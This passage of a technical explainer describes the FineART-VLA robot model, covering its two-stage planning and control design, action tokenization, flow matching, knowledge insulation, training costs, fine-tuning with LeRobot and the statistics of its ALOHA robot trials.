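The software then combines the images, this subtask and the joint positions in a new prompt. It sorts each position into one of 256 bins and adds the bin's number to the prompt as text. For a joint with a range of 180 degrees, each bin would cover about 0.7 degrees, so the model receives slightly rounded positions.

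The action expert, a smaller network attached to the backbone, uses the backbone's internal representation of this prompt to produce an action chunk, which is a block of 50 consecutive commands. Each command has 14 numbers. The recordings have 30 rows a second, so a chunk covers about 1.7 seconds at the operator's original speed.

The model does not correct a chunk while the arms are carrying it out. If the pencil rolls away after 0.2 seconds, the arms keep reaching for its old position until the next chunk begins. Users can request a new chunk before all 50 commands have run. The robot then reacts sooner, but this takes more computation.

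A subtask usually stays in force for several chunks. One of median length, 8.6 seconds, spans about five.

### Two stages in one network

In their announcement, Choghari and colleagues describe FineART-VLA as a model that "plans before it acts". They call the stage that writes the subtask System 2 and the stage that produces the movement System 1. The names come from psychology, where System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking and System 1 is fast, automatic thinking.

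System 2 writes only the next step and does not compare alternatives. Any longer plan comes from repeating this process as the scene changes. Choghari and colleagues compare the method to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before giving an answer.

Choghari and colleagues cite Hi Robot and HAMSTER as examples of two-model systems. In such systems, a developer can replace the planner without retraining the controller, and can use a much larger planner because it runs less often. In FineART-VLA, the planner can be no larger than the backbone.

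Two models, one for planning and one for control, may not work well together. A planner that was never trained on robot data may output an instruction for a movement that the controller cannot perform, or it may describe a movement the controller can perform in wording the controller was not trained on. FineART-VLA avoids much of this problem because both of its stages are trained on the same human-written labels.

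In *π0.5*, the paper that introduced FineART-VLA's base model, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested a design in which GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, chose the subtasks and their own model's control stage carried them out. They gave GPT-4 a description of the task and a list of the most common labels. It did worse than every other planner they tried, including weakened versions of their own. However, GPT-4 was already two years old at the time and had no training on robot data. The experiment shows that a planner benefits from such training, but not that planning and control have to share a network.

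### The base model and the additions

Physical Intelligence introduced π0.5 in April 2025 as a model that could work in homes it had never encountered, cleaning a kitchen or bedroom in sessions of 10 to 15 minutes. Black and colleagues trained it on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in roughly 100 homes, and on a much larger amount of material from other robots and the web. It already used the same network to write a subtask and then to produce the movement.

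The public version can do less because the original developers did not release the parts that predict subtasks and turn actions into tokens, according to *π₀.₅ (Pi05) (LeRobot)*, Hugging Face's page for LeRobot's copy of the model. The public copy takes an instruction and produces movements directly.

Choghari and colleagues added three things to it: training on subtasks, the procedure that writes a subtask before each stretch of movement, and knowledge insulation, a training method that keeps one of the error signals from changing the backbone. FineART-VLA's architecture is therefore mostly an open reconstruction of a design that Physical Intelligence had published but only partly released. Other laboratories can now train the full two-stage system.

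The announcement calls FineART-VLA the first open model of its kind "in LeRobot". The qualification matters because *pi0.5 subtask fine-tune*, a community project built with Physical Intelligence's own code, also trained the public π0.5 to write subtasks. That trial ran for only 100 training steps on 30 episodes, and its page reports a falling training error but no robot results.

FineART-VLA has three main parts:

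| Part | Size | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP image encoder | not given separately | converts each camera image into a form that the backbone can process |
| Gemma backbone | 2 billion parameters | combines images and text, and writes the subtask |
| Action expert | 300 million parameters | produces the action chunk |

SigLIP and Gemma are open models from Google. The action expert has only about a seventh as many parameters, or weights, as the backbone. This helps on a live robot because the expert has to run several times for every chunk of actions.

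### The two stages as a formula

Choghari and colleagues describe the model's outputs with one equation. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

p(s, ã, A | o, task) = p(s | o, task) × p(ã | o, s) × p(A | z)

Here o is the observation (the images and joint positions) and s is the subtask. The model represents the next 50 commands both as a sequence of tokens, ã, and as a chunk of continuous numbers, A. The vertical bar means "given", so p(s | o, task) is the probability of a subtask given the observation and the task.

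That factor, p(s | o, task), describes the planning stage. When the pencil case is open and empty, a well-trained model should assign a high probability to "put the yellow pencil in the blue pencil case" and a low one to "close the blue pencil case".

The factor p(ã | o, s) gives the probability of the movement tokens, given the observation and the subtask. The model needs this factor during training but not when it controls the robot.

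The last factor, p(A | z), is the probability of the movement, represented as continuous numbers, given z, the backbone's internal representation of the observation and the subtask. The action expert generates a chunk from this distribution, and the robot carries it out.

The model uses the whole-task instruction only for planning. The control stage receives the subtask the model has written, not the original request. If a person asks for the blue cup when there is also a red one on the table, and the model writes "pick up the cup", the control stage has no information about which cup the person meant. The annotators' habit of naming colours therefore helps with control as well as planning.

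In the equation, the observation used for planning includes the joint positions, but the paper's appendix lists only the images and the task text in its description of the planning prompt. Anyone rebuilding the model should check the released code to see which inputs the planning step uses.

### Movements as tokens

A language model chooses each token from a fixed list, but a joint position can take any value within a range. Training the backbone to predict movements the way it predicts words therefore requires converting numbers into tokens.

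Early robot models such as RT-2 and OpenVLA sorted each number into a bin and gave each bin its own token. With this method, one FineART-VLA chunk would need 700 tokens. *TokenPB* (2026) also notes that successive commands in a smooth movement are nearly identical, so a model can achieve a low error by copying the most recent token while learning little about the task.

Like π0.5, FineART-VLA uses a more compact method called FAST. In *FAST* (2025), the software first scales each joint's commands to a common range, roughly −1 to 1. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes a series of values as a sum of waves, from slow to fast. JPEG image compression uses the same transform. Most arm movements are smooth, so a few slow waves describe them well and the fast waves have strengths close to zero.

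Next, the software rounds the strengths to whole numbers and puts them in a row, starting with those of the slow waves for all the joints. Finally, it replaces common sequences of numbers, such as a run of zeros, with single tokens. This step is called byte-pair encoding, and developers also use it to divide text into tokens.

For example, a joint might move steadily through the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The transform turns these into four wave strengths: 0.30, −0.22, 0 and −0.02. If the software multiplies them by 10 and rounds, it gets 3, −2, 0 and 0, and byte-pair encoding can shorten the sequence by merging the two zeros. Reversing the steps gives 0.02, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.28, which differ slightly from the original values because of the rounding. A full chunk has 50 values per joint instead of four, so it usually has many more zeros to merge.

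FAST uses the same waves for every dataset but learns its list of merged sequences from robot data. *ActionPiece* (2026) describes newer methods, such as FASTer and OAT, that learn more of the conversion from data. FineART-VLA uses the older FAST method, but the small rounding errors do not reach the robot's motors because the model uses the tokens only during training.

Black and colleagues explain that models learn much faster from well-compressed tokens than from continuous numbers alone, but that tokens are slow on a robot because the large backbone has to produce them one after another. π0.5 and FineART-VLA therefore train on both forms of the same movement and use only the continuous form to move the arms.

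### Which parts of the sequence can use which

Inside the network, images, words and commands form one long sequence. A mechanism called attention lets each item draw on information from others, and the developers specify which connections it may use. Choghari and colleagues use one pattern for writing a subtask and another for producing movement:

| Stage | Part of the sequence | What it can draw on |
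|---|---|---|
| Writing a subtask | Images and task text | each other |
| Writing a subtask | Subtask tokens | images, task text, earlier subtask tokens |
| Producing movement | Images, subtask and joint positions | each other |
| Producing movement | FAST tokens | images, subtask, joint positions, earlier FAST tokens |
| Producing movement | Continuous commands | images, subtask, joint positions, all other commands in the chunk |

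While the model is writing the subtask, each token can depend only on earlier ones, because the later ones do not exist yet. Once the subtask is complete, it becomes part of the input, and all its words are available at once.

The model cannot use the FAST tokens to predict the continuous commands, or the commands to predict the tokens. During training, both describe the movement the operator made. If the action expert had access to the FAST tokens, it could work out the movement from them instead of from the images and the subtask. It would then fail on a real robot, where nobody supplies those tokens.

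The action expert produces all the continuous commands in a chunk together, so each command can depend on the others. This should help it keep the movement smooth and coordinate the two arms, for example when one gripper holds the pencil case open while the other lowers the eraser.

The backbone processes the images and text without using the movement commands, so its output stays the same however often the action expert revises the movement. The software computes that output once for each chunk, stores it and reuses it.

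### From random numbers to a movement

The action expert produces its commands by flow matching. It starts with a chunk of random numbers and changes them in small steps until they form a usable movement. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) contrasts this approach with that of models that build a movement from tokens.

In training, the software takes a real chunk A from the recordings and a chunk of random noise ε, and mixes them:

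x = (1 − τ)A + τε

The number τ sets the amount of noise. At τ = 0, x is the operator's real movement, and at τ = 1 it is pure noise. The action expert receives x and τ, along with the backbone's representation of the images, joint positions and subtask. It has to predict the velocity, which is the direction and rate at which x changes as τ increases:

target velocity = ε − A

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the predicted velocity and this target.

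Suppose the action is a single number, the operator's real command is 0.2, and the random noise is 1.0. Halfway between them, at τ = 0.5, the mixture is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.6. The target velocity is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. The action expert receives 0.6 as input and should output 0.8.

On the robot, the real command is unknown and the process runs backwards. The software starts at τ = 1 with a random number, here again 1.0, and the action expert predicts the velocity. If the velocity stays at 0.8 over ten equal steps, each step subtracts 0.08. The number falls to 0.92 after one step, 0.6 after five, and 0.2 after ten. Starting from −0.5 instead, the correct velocity would be −0.7, and the process would again end at 0.2.

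The action expert predicts a new velocity at every step for all 700 numbers together. Black and colleagues use ten steps in π0.5. Choghari and colleagues do not say how many steps FineART-VLA uses. The two papers also count τ in opposite directions, so τ = 1 means the finished movement in the π0.5 paper and pure noise in the FineART paper.

Predicting a command such as 0.2 directly causes trouble when a situation has more than one good answer. Suppose a vase stands in the way, and half the operators reached around it on the left (−0.5) and half on the right (+0.5). A network that outputs a single value and minimises the squared error will learn to output the average, 0, and the arm will hit the vase.

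With flow matching, the predicted velocity also points towards the average at first, when x is pure noise. But after a few steps, x is a little closer to one of the two real answers, and the velocity turns towards that one. So some random starting points lead to the left answer and others to the right, and few end in the middle.

### Three ways to run the model

The same trained weights can control the robot in three ways, which differ in the source of the sentence that guides the movement.

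In flat mode, the software passes the task text straight to the control stage for every chunk, and the model writes no subtasks. Choghari and colleagues use this mode for comparison models that were not trained to write subtasks. It suits FineART-VLA less well because its control stage was trained on short step descriptions throughout mid-training. The training software can randomly leave out the subtask so that a model also learns to act on the task text alone, but the researchers kept this option off. A request such as "put the cup on the shelf" may still work because it resembles a step description, but "prepare breakfast" does not resemble one.

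π0.5 coped well without written subtasks. When Black and colleagues trained it on subtasks but gave the control stage only the task text, it came second among the versions they tested, behind the full two-stage model. Much of the benefit of subtask training was thus already in the weights, whether or not the model wrote anything down on the robot.

FineART-VLA's standard mode is hierarchical. A person gives the overall goal, and the model writes a one-sentence subtask based on the current images. The control stage follows that subtask for several chunks until the model writes a new one.

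In interactive mode, an operator types each subtask and the model does no planning. The operator can change the instruction during a movement without reloading the model or reconnecting the robot. If the robot normally pauses while the model computes, the software discards any waiting commands from the old instruction. If the arms keep moving while the model computes the next chunk of commands, the software blends the new commands with the remaining old ones. Blending prevents a sudden jerk, but the old instruction may briefly continue to affect the movement.

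A program can supply the instructions as a person can, so a developer could connect a larger vision-language model as the planner and turn FineART-VLA back into a two-model system.

### When to ask for the next step

In hierarchical mode, the software requests a new subtask at an interval set by the user, counted from when the previous subtask took effect. Each time, the model receives the original goal and the current images, but no list of the steps it has already completed. The software does not detect whether a step is finished.

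The robot may therefore wait too long for its next subtask. Suppose the model writes a subtask every 5 seconds and the robot finishes placing the pencil after 6. The model correctly repeats the same subtask at 5 seconds and cannot write a new one until 10, so for 4 seconds the control stage works from an instruction that the robot has already carried out. The recordings contain few examples of this, because an annotator's label ends when the step does. The arm might hover, pick the pencil up again, or start the next step because the images resemble the beginning of one. If steps end at random moments within the interval, the average delay is half the interval, or 2.5 seconds here, which adds up to about half a minute over a 13-step task.

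The model can also move on to the next subtask too early. If the request comes while the gripper is holding the eraser just above the open pencil case, the image may look almost the same as one with the eraser inside. The model may then write "close the blue pencil case", and the arms will start to close it around the gripper. The control stage receives only the subtask, so it cannot use the original task to correct the mistake, and the error lasts at least until the next request.

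The model can also repeat a step it has already completed. Black and colleagues saw a similar fault in π0.5, which sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away.

Shorter intervals reduce the waiting, but the backbone has to write a sentence more often, which takes more computing time and creates more chances to switch steps at the wrong moment. With longer intervals, the robot follows a wrong subtask for longer.

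Asking again lets the model retry a subtask that failed. If the robot drops the pencil, the next images show it on the table, and the model can write the same subtask again. A program that moved down a fixed list after a set time would go on to the eraser anyway.

In interactive mode, a person decides what the next step is and when the last one has finished. For example, the operator can wait until the pencil is in the case before typing the next instruction, which removes timing errors as well as planning errors. To get the same timing without a person, a developer would have to add a separate detector that recognises when a step is complete and requests the next one.

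## How was the model trained, and how can others adapt it?

Choghari and colleagues started from the public π0.5 weights and trained them on FineART for about a week, using eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. Other groups can continue training the model on their own recordings with LeRobot's tools, probably on a single large GPU.

### The training objective

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's predictions are. FineART-VLA's training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

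L = λ_flow × L_flow + λ_fast × L_fast + λ_text × L_text

| Loss | Error it measures | Weight (λ) |
|---|---|---|
| L_flow | the action expert's error in predicting the flow-matching velocity | 10 |
| L_fast | the backbone's error in predicting the FAST movement tokens | 1 |
| L_text | the backbone's error in predicting the words of the subtask | 0 or 1 |

L_flow is a squared difference between numbers. The other two losses use cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, 0.69 if it is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01, so confident mistakes produce a very high loss.

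The flow and language losses have different typical sizes, so the weight of 10 on the flow loss doesn't make movement ten times as important as language. For example, a flow loss of 0.05 contributes 0.5 after weighting, which is less than the loss from a single correct token to which the model assigns a 50% probability.

Setting the weight on subtask text to 1 trains the model to write subtasks and to act on them. Setting it to 0 removes the training in writing subtasks and also replaces the subtask in the movement examples with the whole-task instruction. Comparing the two settings therefore measures the combined effect of practice in planning and more specific movement instructions.

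The researchers add a very small fourth term, called a z-loss, to keep the language output stable. The backbone scores each of about 257,000 possible tokens and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so cross-entropy alone does not stop all the scores from drifting upwards together. The z-loss penalises that drift, with a weight of 0.0001.

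### Two kinds of training example

The software adjusts the model's weights after each batch of 64 samples. With subtask training switched on, about 19 samples in each batch (30%) train the model to name the subtask, and about 45 (70%) train it to move.

The frame at 30.0 seconds in the invented pencil-case episode could be used as a planning sample or a movement sample. As a planning sample, the model receives the images and the instruction "put the stationery in the pencil case and place it on the tray", and must predict the annotator's label, "put the white eraser in the blue pencil case". As a movement sample, the model receives the images, the joint positions and that label, and must predict what the operator did from 30.0 to about 31.7 seconds, both as FAST tokens and as continuous commands.

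The subtask in movement samples always comes from a human annotator, so the control stage isn't trained to handle the planning stage's mistakes, such as an instruction to close the case while the gripper is still inside it. These mistakes can occur on the robot, where the subtask usually comes from the model itself.

Planning samples also replace some of the movement samples. Over the whole run, a model with subtask training trains on about 13.4 million movement samples, while the comparison models without it train only on movement and use 19.2 million, or 43% more. If the model with subtask training still moves better, the reason can't be that it trained on more movement samples.

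To make fuller use of each movement sample, the software mixes the operator's commands with random noise in several ways, five by default. The action expert predicts the velocity for each mixture, and the software averages the losses. The backbone, which needs most of the computation, processes the images and text only once per sample.

### How the action expert can damage the backbone

To reduce a loss, the software calculates its gradient, which measures how a small change to each weight would affect the loss. It works backwards through the network, from the output to the earliest layers. The action expert depends on the backbone's internal representation, so the calculation for the flow loss normally continues into the backbone, and the backbone's weights change too.

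This causes trouble when developers attach a new action expert to a trained vision-language model. The expert starts with random weights, so its first predictions are meaningless, and the resulting gradients change the backbone to suit an untrained expert. Those changes can overwrite what the backbone had learned about objects and words, and the robot may then follow instructions less well.

*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of attaching an action expert that uses flow matching or diffusion, a related method. Attaching one without protecting the backbone significantly slowed training and reduced how much of the original model's knowledge carried over to the robot. The paper's remedy, knowledge insulation, stops the flow loss from updating the backbone. Choghari and colleagues summarise the benefits as better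 instruction-following, better performance with new objects and surroundings, and training that converges about 7.5 times as fast.

Those benefits may be smaller for FineART-VLA because it started from the public π0.5 weights, which already include a trained action expert. The first gradients would have been far less disruptive than those from a new expert. Insulation could still help, because a week of training to reduce errors in continuous movements might otherwise gradually weaken the backbone's language abilities. In the ALOHA trials, the insulated models had somewhat higher average success rates than the others.

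### Knowledge insulation step by step

The action expert gets information from the backbone through attention. In each layer, the backbone turns every item in its sequence, such as a word or a patch of an image, into two lists of numbers called a key and a value. The action expert produces lists of its own, called queries, and compares them with the keys to decide how much weight each item should get. It then takes a weighted average of the values. In simplified form:

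expert's attention = softmax(Q × Kᵀ / √d) × V

Q holds the expert's queries, and K and V hold the keys and values from both the backbone and the expert. d is the number of entries in each key, and softmax turns the comparisons between queries and keys into weights that add up to 1.

Knowledge insulation passes the backbone's keys and values through a stop-gradient operation, written sg. In the forward calculation, which produces the movement, sg(x) equals x. In the backward calculation, the software treats sg(x) as a constant, so its gradient is zero.

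A network with two weights shows the effect. Suppose the backbone multiplies its input by a weight of 2, and the action expert multiplies the result by a weight of 0.5. An input of 1 then becomes 2 after the backbone and 1 after the expert. If the correct output is 0.6, the error is 0.4 and the squared loss is 0.16.

| | Without insulation | With insulation |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Loss | 0.16 | 0.16 |
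| Gradient for the expert's weight | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Gradient for the backbone's weight | 0.4 | 0 |

The output and the loss are the same in both columns, so insulation needs no extra computation on the robot. Without insulation, the software would lower both weights to bring the output closer to 0.6, but with insulation it lowers only the expert's weight, and the expert has to learn to use the backbone as it is. The two methods therefore produce different weights by the end of training.

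Choghari and colleagues apply the stop-gradient in every layer. If they omitted it from one layer, gradients from the flow loss would enter the backbone there and change all the earlier layers too. The gradients have no other route into the backbone, because it never uses the action expert's calculations.

The other two losses come from the backbone's own output and don't pass through a stop-gradient:

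| Loss | Changes the backbone without insulation | Changes the backbone with insulation | Changes the action expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous movements (flow) | yes | no | yes |
| Movement tokens (FAST) | yes | yes | no |
| Subtask text | yes | yes | no |

The FAST tokens are therefore essential to an insulated model. Training the backbone to predict them teaches it to represent details that matter for movement, such as the exact position of a cup's handle. Without them, the backbone would learn only to name subtasks, and the action expert would have to control the arms using representations learned for that purpose.

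Insulation also makes the flow loss's weight of 10 matter much less. Without insulation, this weight increases the flow loss's influence on the backbone relative to the other two losses. With insulation, only the flow loss trains the action expert, and the training algorithm, AdamW, largely cancels the constant factor because it scales each adjustment relative to the typical size of recent gradients. The measured benefit of insulation might therefore have been smaller with a lower weight.

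An insulated backbone can still lose general knowledge, because insulation doesn't prevent changes caused by the FAST and text losses. FineART was the only dataset in the mid-training run, so for 300,000 steps the backbone was trained only on images of one kind of robot and short descriptions of its work.

### Balancing large and small tasks

FineART's tasks differ so much in size that if the software picked frames at random from the whole dataset, it would spend most of the run on the largest ones. Choghari and colleagues instead have it pick a task first and then a frame from that task. The probability of picking task i is:

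p(i) = n_i^α / Σ_j n_j^α

Here n_i is the number of frames in task i, excluding frames where the robot is idle. The denominator sums over all 151 tasks so that the probabilities add up to 1. The exponent α sets how strongly a task's size affects its probability. The researchers took this formula from the π0.5 paper and set α to 0.5, so each task's probability is proportional to the square root of its size.

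Suppose a dataset had only two tasks, one with 1,000,000 frames and the other with 10,000:

| α | Share of samples from the large task | Share from the small task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (in proportion to size) | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 (used for FineART-VLA) | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| 0 (all tasks equal) | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The large task has 100 times as many frames as the small one, but at α = 0.5 the software picks it only ten times as often. Each frame of the small task is therefore ten times as likely to appear in training as a frame of the large one. At α = 0, it would be 100 times as likely, and the model would train on the same few recordings of the small task over and over.

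Picking the task first also avoids a limit in PyTorch, the software library used for training. Its standard random-sampling function can choose among at most about 16.8 million options, and FineART has 185.5 million frames.

Within a task, this method gives every active frame the same chance of being sampled, so a ten-second reach gets ten times as many samples as a one-second insertion. The last half-second of each subtask matters a lot for learning when to move on to the next, but it makes up only about 4% of all frames.

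### A week on eight chips

Each mid-training run lasted 300,000 steps and took about a week on one computer with eight H100s. At 64 samples per step, the model processed 19.2 million samples, equal to about 10% of the dataset's frames.

Training on 10% of the frames used much more than 10% of the information, because neighbouring frames are a thirtieth of a second apart and look almost the same. The software drew about 470 samples from each episode on average, or one every third of a second. Each movement sample also includes the next 50 commands, so the average recorded command appeared in training between three and four times.

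The model was trained less on language, with about 5.8 million planning samples for 533,913 subtask labels, or 11 per label on average. Some of FineART's 110,299 wordings occur only once, so the model would have had to write each of those only about 11 times during training.

Choghari and colleagues expect that longer training would show a larger benefit from step labels. That is plausible, but they have not tested it. More training could also help the models without step labels catch up, or cause the backbone to lose more of its general knowledge. The researchers completed their planned training schedule, gradually reducing the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, to a fifth of its peak by the end. To find out what more training does, another group would have to run a longer schedule both with and without step labels.

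One run used 1,344 chip-hours. Rental prices for H100s vary widely, but a run would cost about $4,000 at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, or about $2,700 at $2. The project needed at least seven runs. Four tested the combinations of subtask training and insulation, one left out the contact-rich tasks, and two used other datasets for comparison. If all seven took equally long, they would cost about $28,000 at $3 per chip-hour. At the same price, a single full pass through FineART would cost about $39,000 and take almost ten weeks on the same computer.

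Making the dataset probably cost much more than training one model on it. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, 1,718 hours of recording would cost about $34,000, not counting robots, table preparation or annotation. Training a model on FineART may well be affordable for a university group that could not pay to record the dataset.

### From stored labels to training samples

Users load the dataset in LeRobot under the name `lerobot/FineART`. They then have to specify how the software turns each stored label into a training sample, because the same label can be the answer in one sample and part of the input in another.

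LeRobot uses short configuration files called recipes for this. As Hugging Face explains, a recipe selects the annotations that apply to a sampled frame and puts them into a text template. For example, the expression `active_at(t, style=subtask)` finds the subtask active at time t. The recipe also marks which text the model must write and whether the sample trains movement. A recipe can combine several sample types in fixed proportions, as in the 30/70 split between planning and movement.

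Users can therefore change the training method without editing the dataset. A group that wants to train the model more on planning could change the proportions in the recipe to 50/50. Another group could add a different kind of sample, such as questions about what a camera shows, if its recordings have the necessary annotations.

### Labelling new recordings

A laboratory that wants to fine-tune FineART-VLA with subtask training needs step labels for its own recordings. LeRobot's `lerobot-annotate` command can generate them automatically, by default using the open vision-language model Qwen3.6-27B.

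The command takes a frame every half-second from one camera. It arranges the frames in grids called contact sheets and prints the time in the corner of each frame, so the model can read when something happened. Each request covers up to 60 frames, or 30 seconds. The software would need about six requests for an average-length FineART episode and would then join the results.

According to Hugging Face, the model first describes only what it can see, without guessing the purpose of the task, and then uses this description and the contact sheets to divide the episode into steps. Under the instructions, a new step begins when something physically changes, such as when the gripper grasps or releases an object, or when the object reaches a new place. Finally, the software closes any gaps so that every frame has exactly one subtask.

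This free alternative to Scale's annotation service is based partly on Scale's own research. Hugging Face credits the contact sheets to Macrodata Labs, which works on labelling robot video, and notes that Macrodata built on Scale's earlier work on describing long videos.

The automatic steps are likely to be shorter than FineART's. An annotator might label a whole movement "put the yellow pencil in the blue pencil case". The command's rule starts a new step once the gripper holds the pencil, so the same movement becomes two steps. A model that has learned FineART's longer steps would have to adjust to the shorter ones during fine-tuning. To keep FineART's style, users can edit the command's instructions to the vision-language model.

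The default settings also suit short episodes, allowing at most eight subtasks in each. FineART averages 13 per episode, so users with long tasks should raise the limit. Since the command is poor at placing boundaries between subtasks, it makes sense to label a few episodes first and compare the labels with the video.

People can also label subtasks by hand in a web browser with Hugging Face's *Annotation Studio*. It loads any LeRobot dataset, lets a user step through the episodes and add subtasks, and exports the labels in a form ready for training. Fifty episodes with 13 steps each would need 650 labels, which is manageable for a small team. Labeling by hand is also likely to give more accurate subtask boundaries than the automatic command.

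### Fine-tuning and hardware

The `lerobot-train` command runs the fine-tuning. The user has to specify the dataset, model type, starting weights, recipe, number format and kind of chip, as an example in Hugging Face's *PI0.5 v2 initialization checkpoint* shows. That example is for `pi052`, LeRobot's version of π0.5 with support for subtask text and FAST tokens. The command for FineART-VLA should look much the same, with different starting weights.

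A laboratory could also use the `pi052` starting weights to test whether mid-training on FineART helps with its own tasks. These weights have the same values as the public π0.5, with no additional training in writing subtasks. The laboratory could fine-tune both them and FineART-VLA on the same recordings, then try both models on its robot. If the two succeeded equally often, the mid-training would have added little for those tasks.

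Fine-tuning takes much less time than mid-training. To adapt the model to the YAM robot, Choghari and colleagues trained it for 5,000 more steps on five tasks, with 10 to 250 episodes per task. At the batch size and speed of mid-training, this would take about three hours on eight H100s, or roughly a day on one. It would cost less than $70 at $3 per chip-hour.

Memory is the main obstacle to using a smaller chip. The backbone and action expert have 2.3 billion weights, which take up about 4.6 gigabytes at two bytes each. During training, the software also stores a gradient and two running averages for every weight. If these also take two bytes each, the total is about 18 gigabytes, not counting the image encoder and the intermediate results for each sample.

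An H100, which usually has 80 gigabytes of memory, is large enough. In the FineART runs, each chip handled eight samples at a time. The community project *pi0.5 subtask fine-tune* also used batches of eight on a single H100 when it trained π0.5 to write subtasks.

A method called LoRA can reduce the memory needed. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights, so the software needs gradients and running averages only for those. *VLASH Forge*, an independent project built on LeRobot, advertises fine-tuning of π0.5 with LoRA in 12 gigabytes of memory, which some gaming graphics cards have. FineART-VLA is about the same size as π0.5, so a similar saving should be possible. However, training so few weights may not work as well for a robot that differs greatly from ALOHA.

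According to Hugging Face, π0.5 falls under the Gemma licence because it derives from PaliGemma, a Google vision-language model. So Google's terms probably apply to FineART-VLA too.

### Which model is available to download?

The published model is called `FineART-VLA-subtask-midtrained`. The name indicates that it came from one of the two main runs, out of four, that used subtask training, but not which one. Run 1.1 combined subtask training with knowledge insulation, while Run 1.3 used subtask training alone.

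Run 1.1 is the more likely match. Choghari and colleagues define FineART-VLA as a model with knowledge insulation, call Run 1.1 their best-performing checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights), and use it for the YAM experiments.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to repeat the results. In the paper's summary, the researchers credit "FineART-VLA" with large gains in following spatial instructions and in working under step-by-step human guidance, but both results come from Run 1.3, which was trained without insulation. If the download is Run 1.1, its weights are not the ones that produced those gains. Insulation affects only the training, so users can't identify the run from the network's structure and need to check the training settings saved with the model.

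## Do step labels make the robot better at its tasks?

Training on step labels clearly helped ALOHA in three tests: folding a towel, putting a donut in the bin named in the instruction, and carrying out steps that a person supplied one at a time. Averaged over a suite of six tasks, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. On the simplest task in the suite, models trained on step labels did worse than models trained without them.

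### How the trials worked

Choghari and colleagues ran 25 rollouts (trials on a real robot) of each trained model on each task. They chose 25 starting arrangements per task in advance, fixing the position and orientation of the objects, and used the same 25 for every model so that none could score higher by getting easier arrangements.

The researchers report a success rate and a progress rate. The success rate is the share of rollouts in which the robot completes the whole task. The progress rate is the average share of a task's stages that the robot completes across all rollouts, including failed ones. For example, putting a cup on a shelf has four stages: approaching the cup, grasping it, moving it towards the shelf and placing it. If the robot carries the cup to the shelf and then drops it, the rollout gets 75% for progress but counts as a failure.

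The suite mixes familiar and unfamiliar work:

| Task | Stages | Relation to the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a shelf | 4 | steps appear in the same words |
| Fold a towel | 8 | steps appear in the same words |
| Insert a flower in a vase | 4 | similar insertions, different instructions |
| Insert a tool into a pegboard holder | 4 | similar insertions, different instructions |
| Put a cup on a saucer | 4 | no saucers |
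| Sort two tools into the right bins | 8 | no sorting of tools by type |

In their announcement, Choghari and colleagues present the results under the heading "3,400 Real-World Evaluations". About a quarter of those rollouts took place on ALOHA:

| Experiment | Robot | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask training and knowledge insulation: four models, six tasks | ALOHA | 600 |
| Contact-rich data removed: one model, six tasks | ALOHA | 150 |
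| Donut into the named bin: two models | ALOHA | 50 |
| Breakfast: two models, each with and without a person's guidance | ALOHA | 100 |
| Transfer to a different robot: 18 models | YAM | 2,500 |

The paper's summary highlights two gains on ALOHA, from 32% to 100% and from 16% to 76%. Each of them rests on 50 rollouts.

All five models in the ALOHA trials were mid-trained on FineART, and the researchers did not run the public π0.5 on this robot. The trials therefore compare different ways of using FineART, but do not measure how much the recordings themselves improved performance on ALOHA.

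### How big a gap has to be

With 25 rollouts, each success adds 4 percentage points to the success rate, so luck in one or two rollouts changes the score noticeably. The standard error measures this effect as the typical distance between a measured rate and the rate that endless rollouts would give. Choghari and colleagues estimate it at about 9 points for a single task and 3 to 4 points for a model's average over all six tasks.

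The gap between two models' scores has a larger error than either score alone, because both scores are uncertain. Its standard error is about 13 points for a single task and about 5 for the six-task average. Researchers usually want a gap of about twice the standard error before they rule out chance, so two models need to differ by about 25 points on one task, or 10 points on the average. The threshold is lower when both success rates are close to 0% or 100%, where scores vary less.

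Other robotics researchers recommend more trials than this. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, recommends about 100 real rollouts for each reported rate, which gives a margin of error of at most ten percentage points. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, recommends at least 100 episodes per task to detect differences smaller than ten points. Real trials take more work than simulated ones, though, because a person has to reset the table before each one. Choghari and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their sample and advise readers to look for large, consistent effects.

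The standard errors cover only random variation between individual rollouts. The researchers trained each version of the model once, and a second run with the same settings would have produced somewhat different weights and scores. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that trials may also be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator. In that case, 150 rollouts carry less information than 150 independent ones. The FineART paper does not mention whether the people who scored the trials knew which model they were testing, which could influence close calls, such as whether a towel counts as folded.

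### Four models on six tasks

The main experiment tests subtask training together with knowledge insulation (KI), which stops the error signal of the continuous movements from changing the backbone. Choghari and colleagues trained one model with both, one with neither, and one with each alone. The table gives their success rates over all six tasks:

| | With KI | Without KI |
|---|---|---|
| With subtask training | 28.0% (42 of 150) | 24.7% (37 of 150) |
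| Without subtask training | 26.0% (39 of 150) | 17.3% (26 of 150) |

Even the best model failed in almost three-quarters of its rollouts. The ranking favours FineART-VLA's combination of both methods, but most of the gaps are small. A standard statistical test on the counts shows how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large between two equally good models:

| Comparison | Gap | Probability by chance |
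|---|---|---|
| Both methods and neither | 10.7 points | 3% |
| KI only and neither | 8.7 points | 7% |
| Subtask training only and neither | 7.3 points | 12% |
| Both methods and subtask training only | 3.3 points | 51% |
| Both methods and KI only | 2.0 points | 70% |

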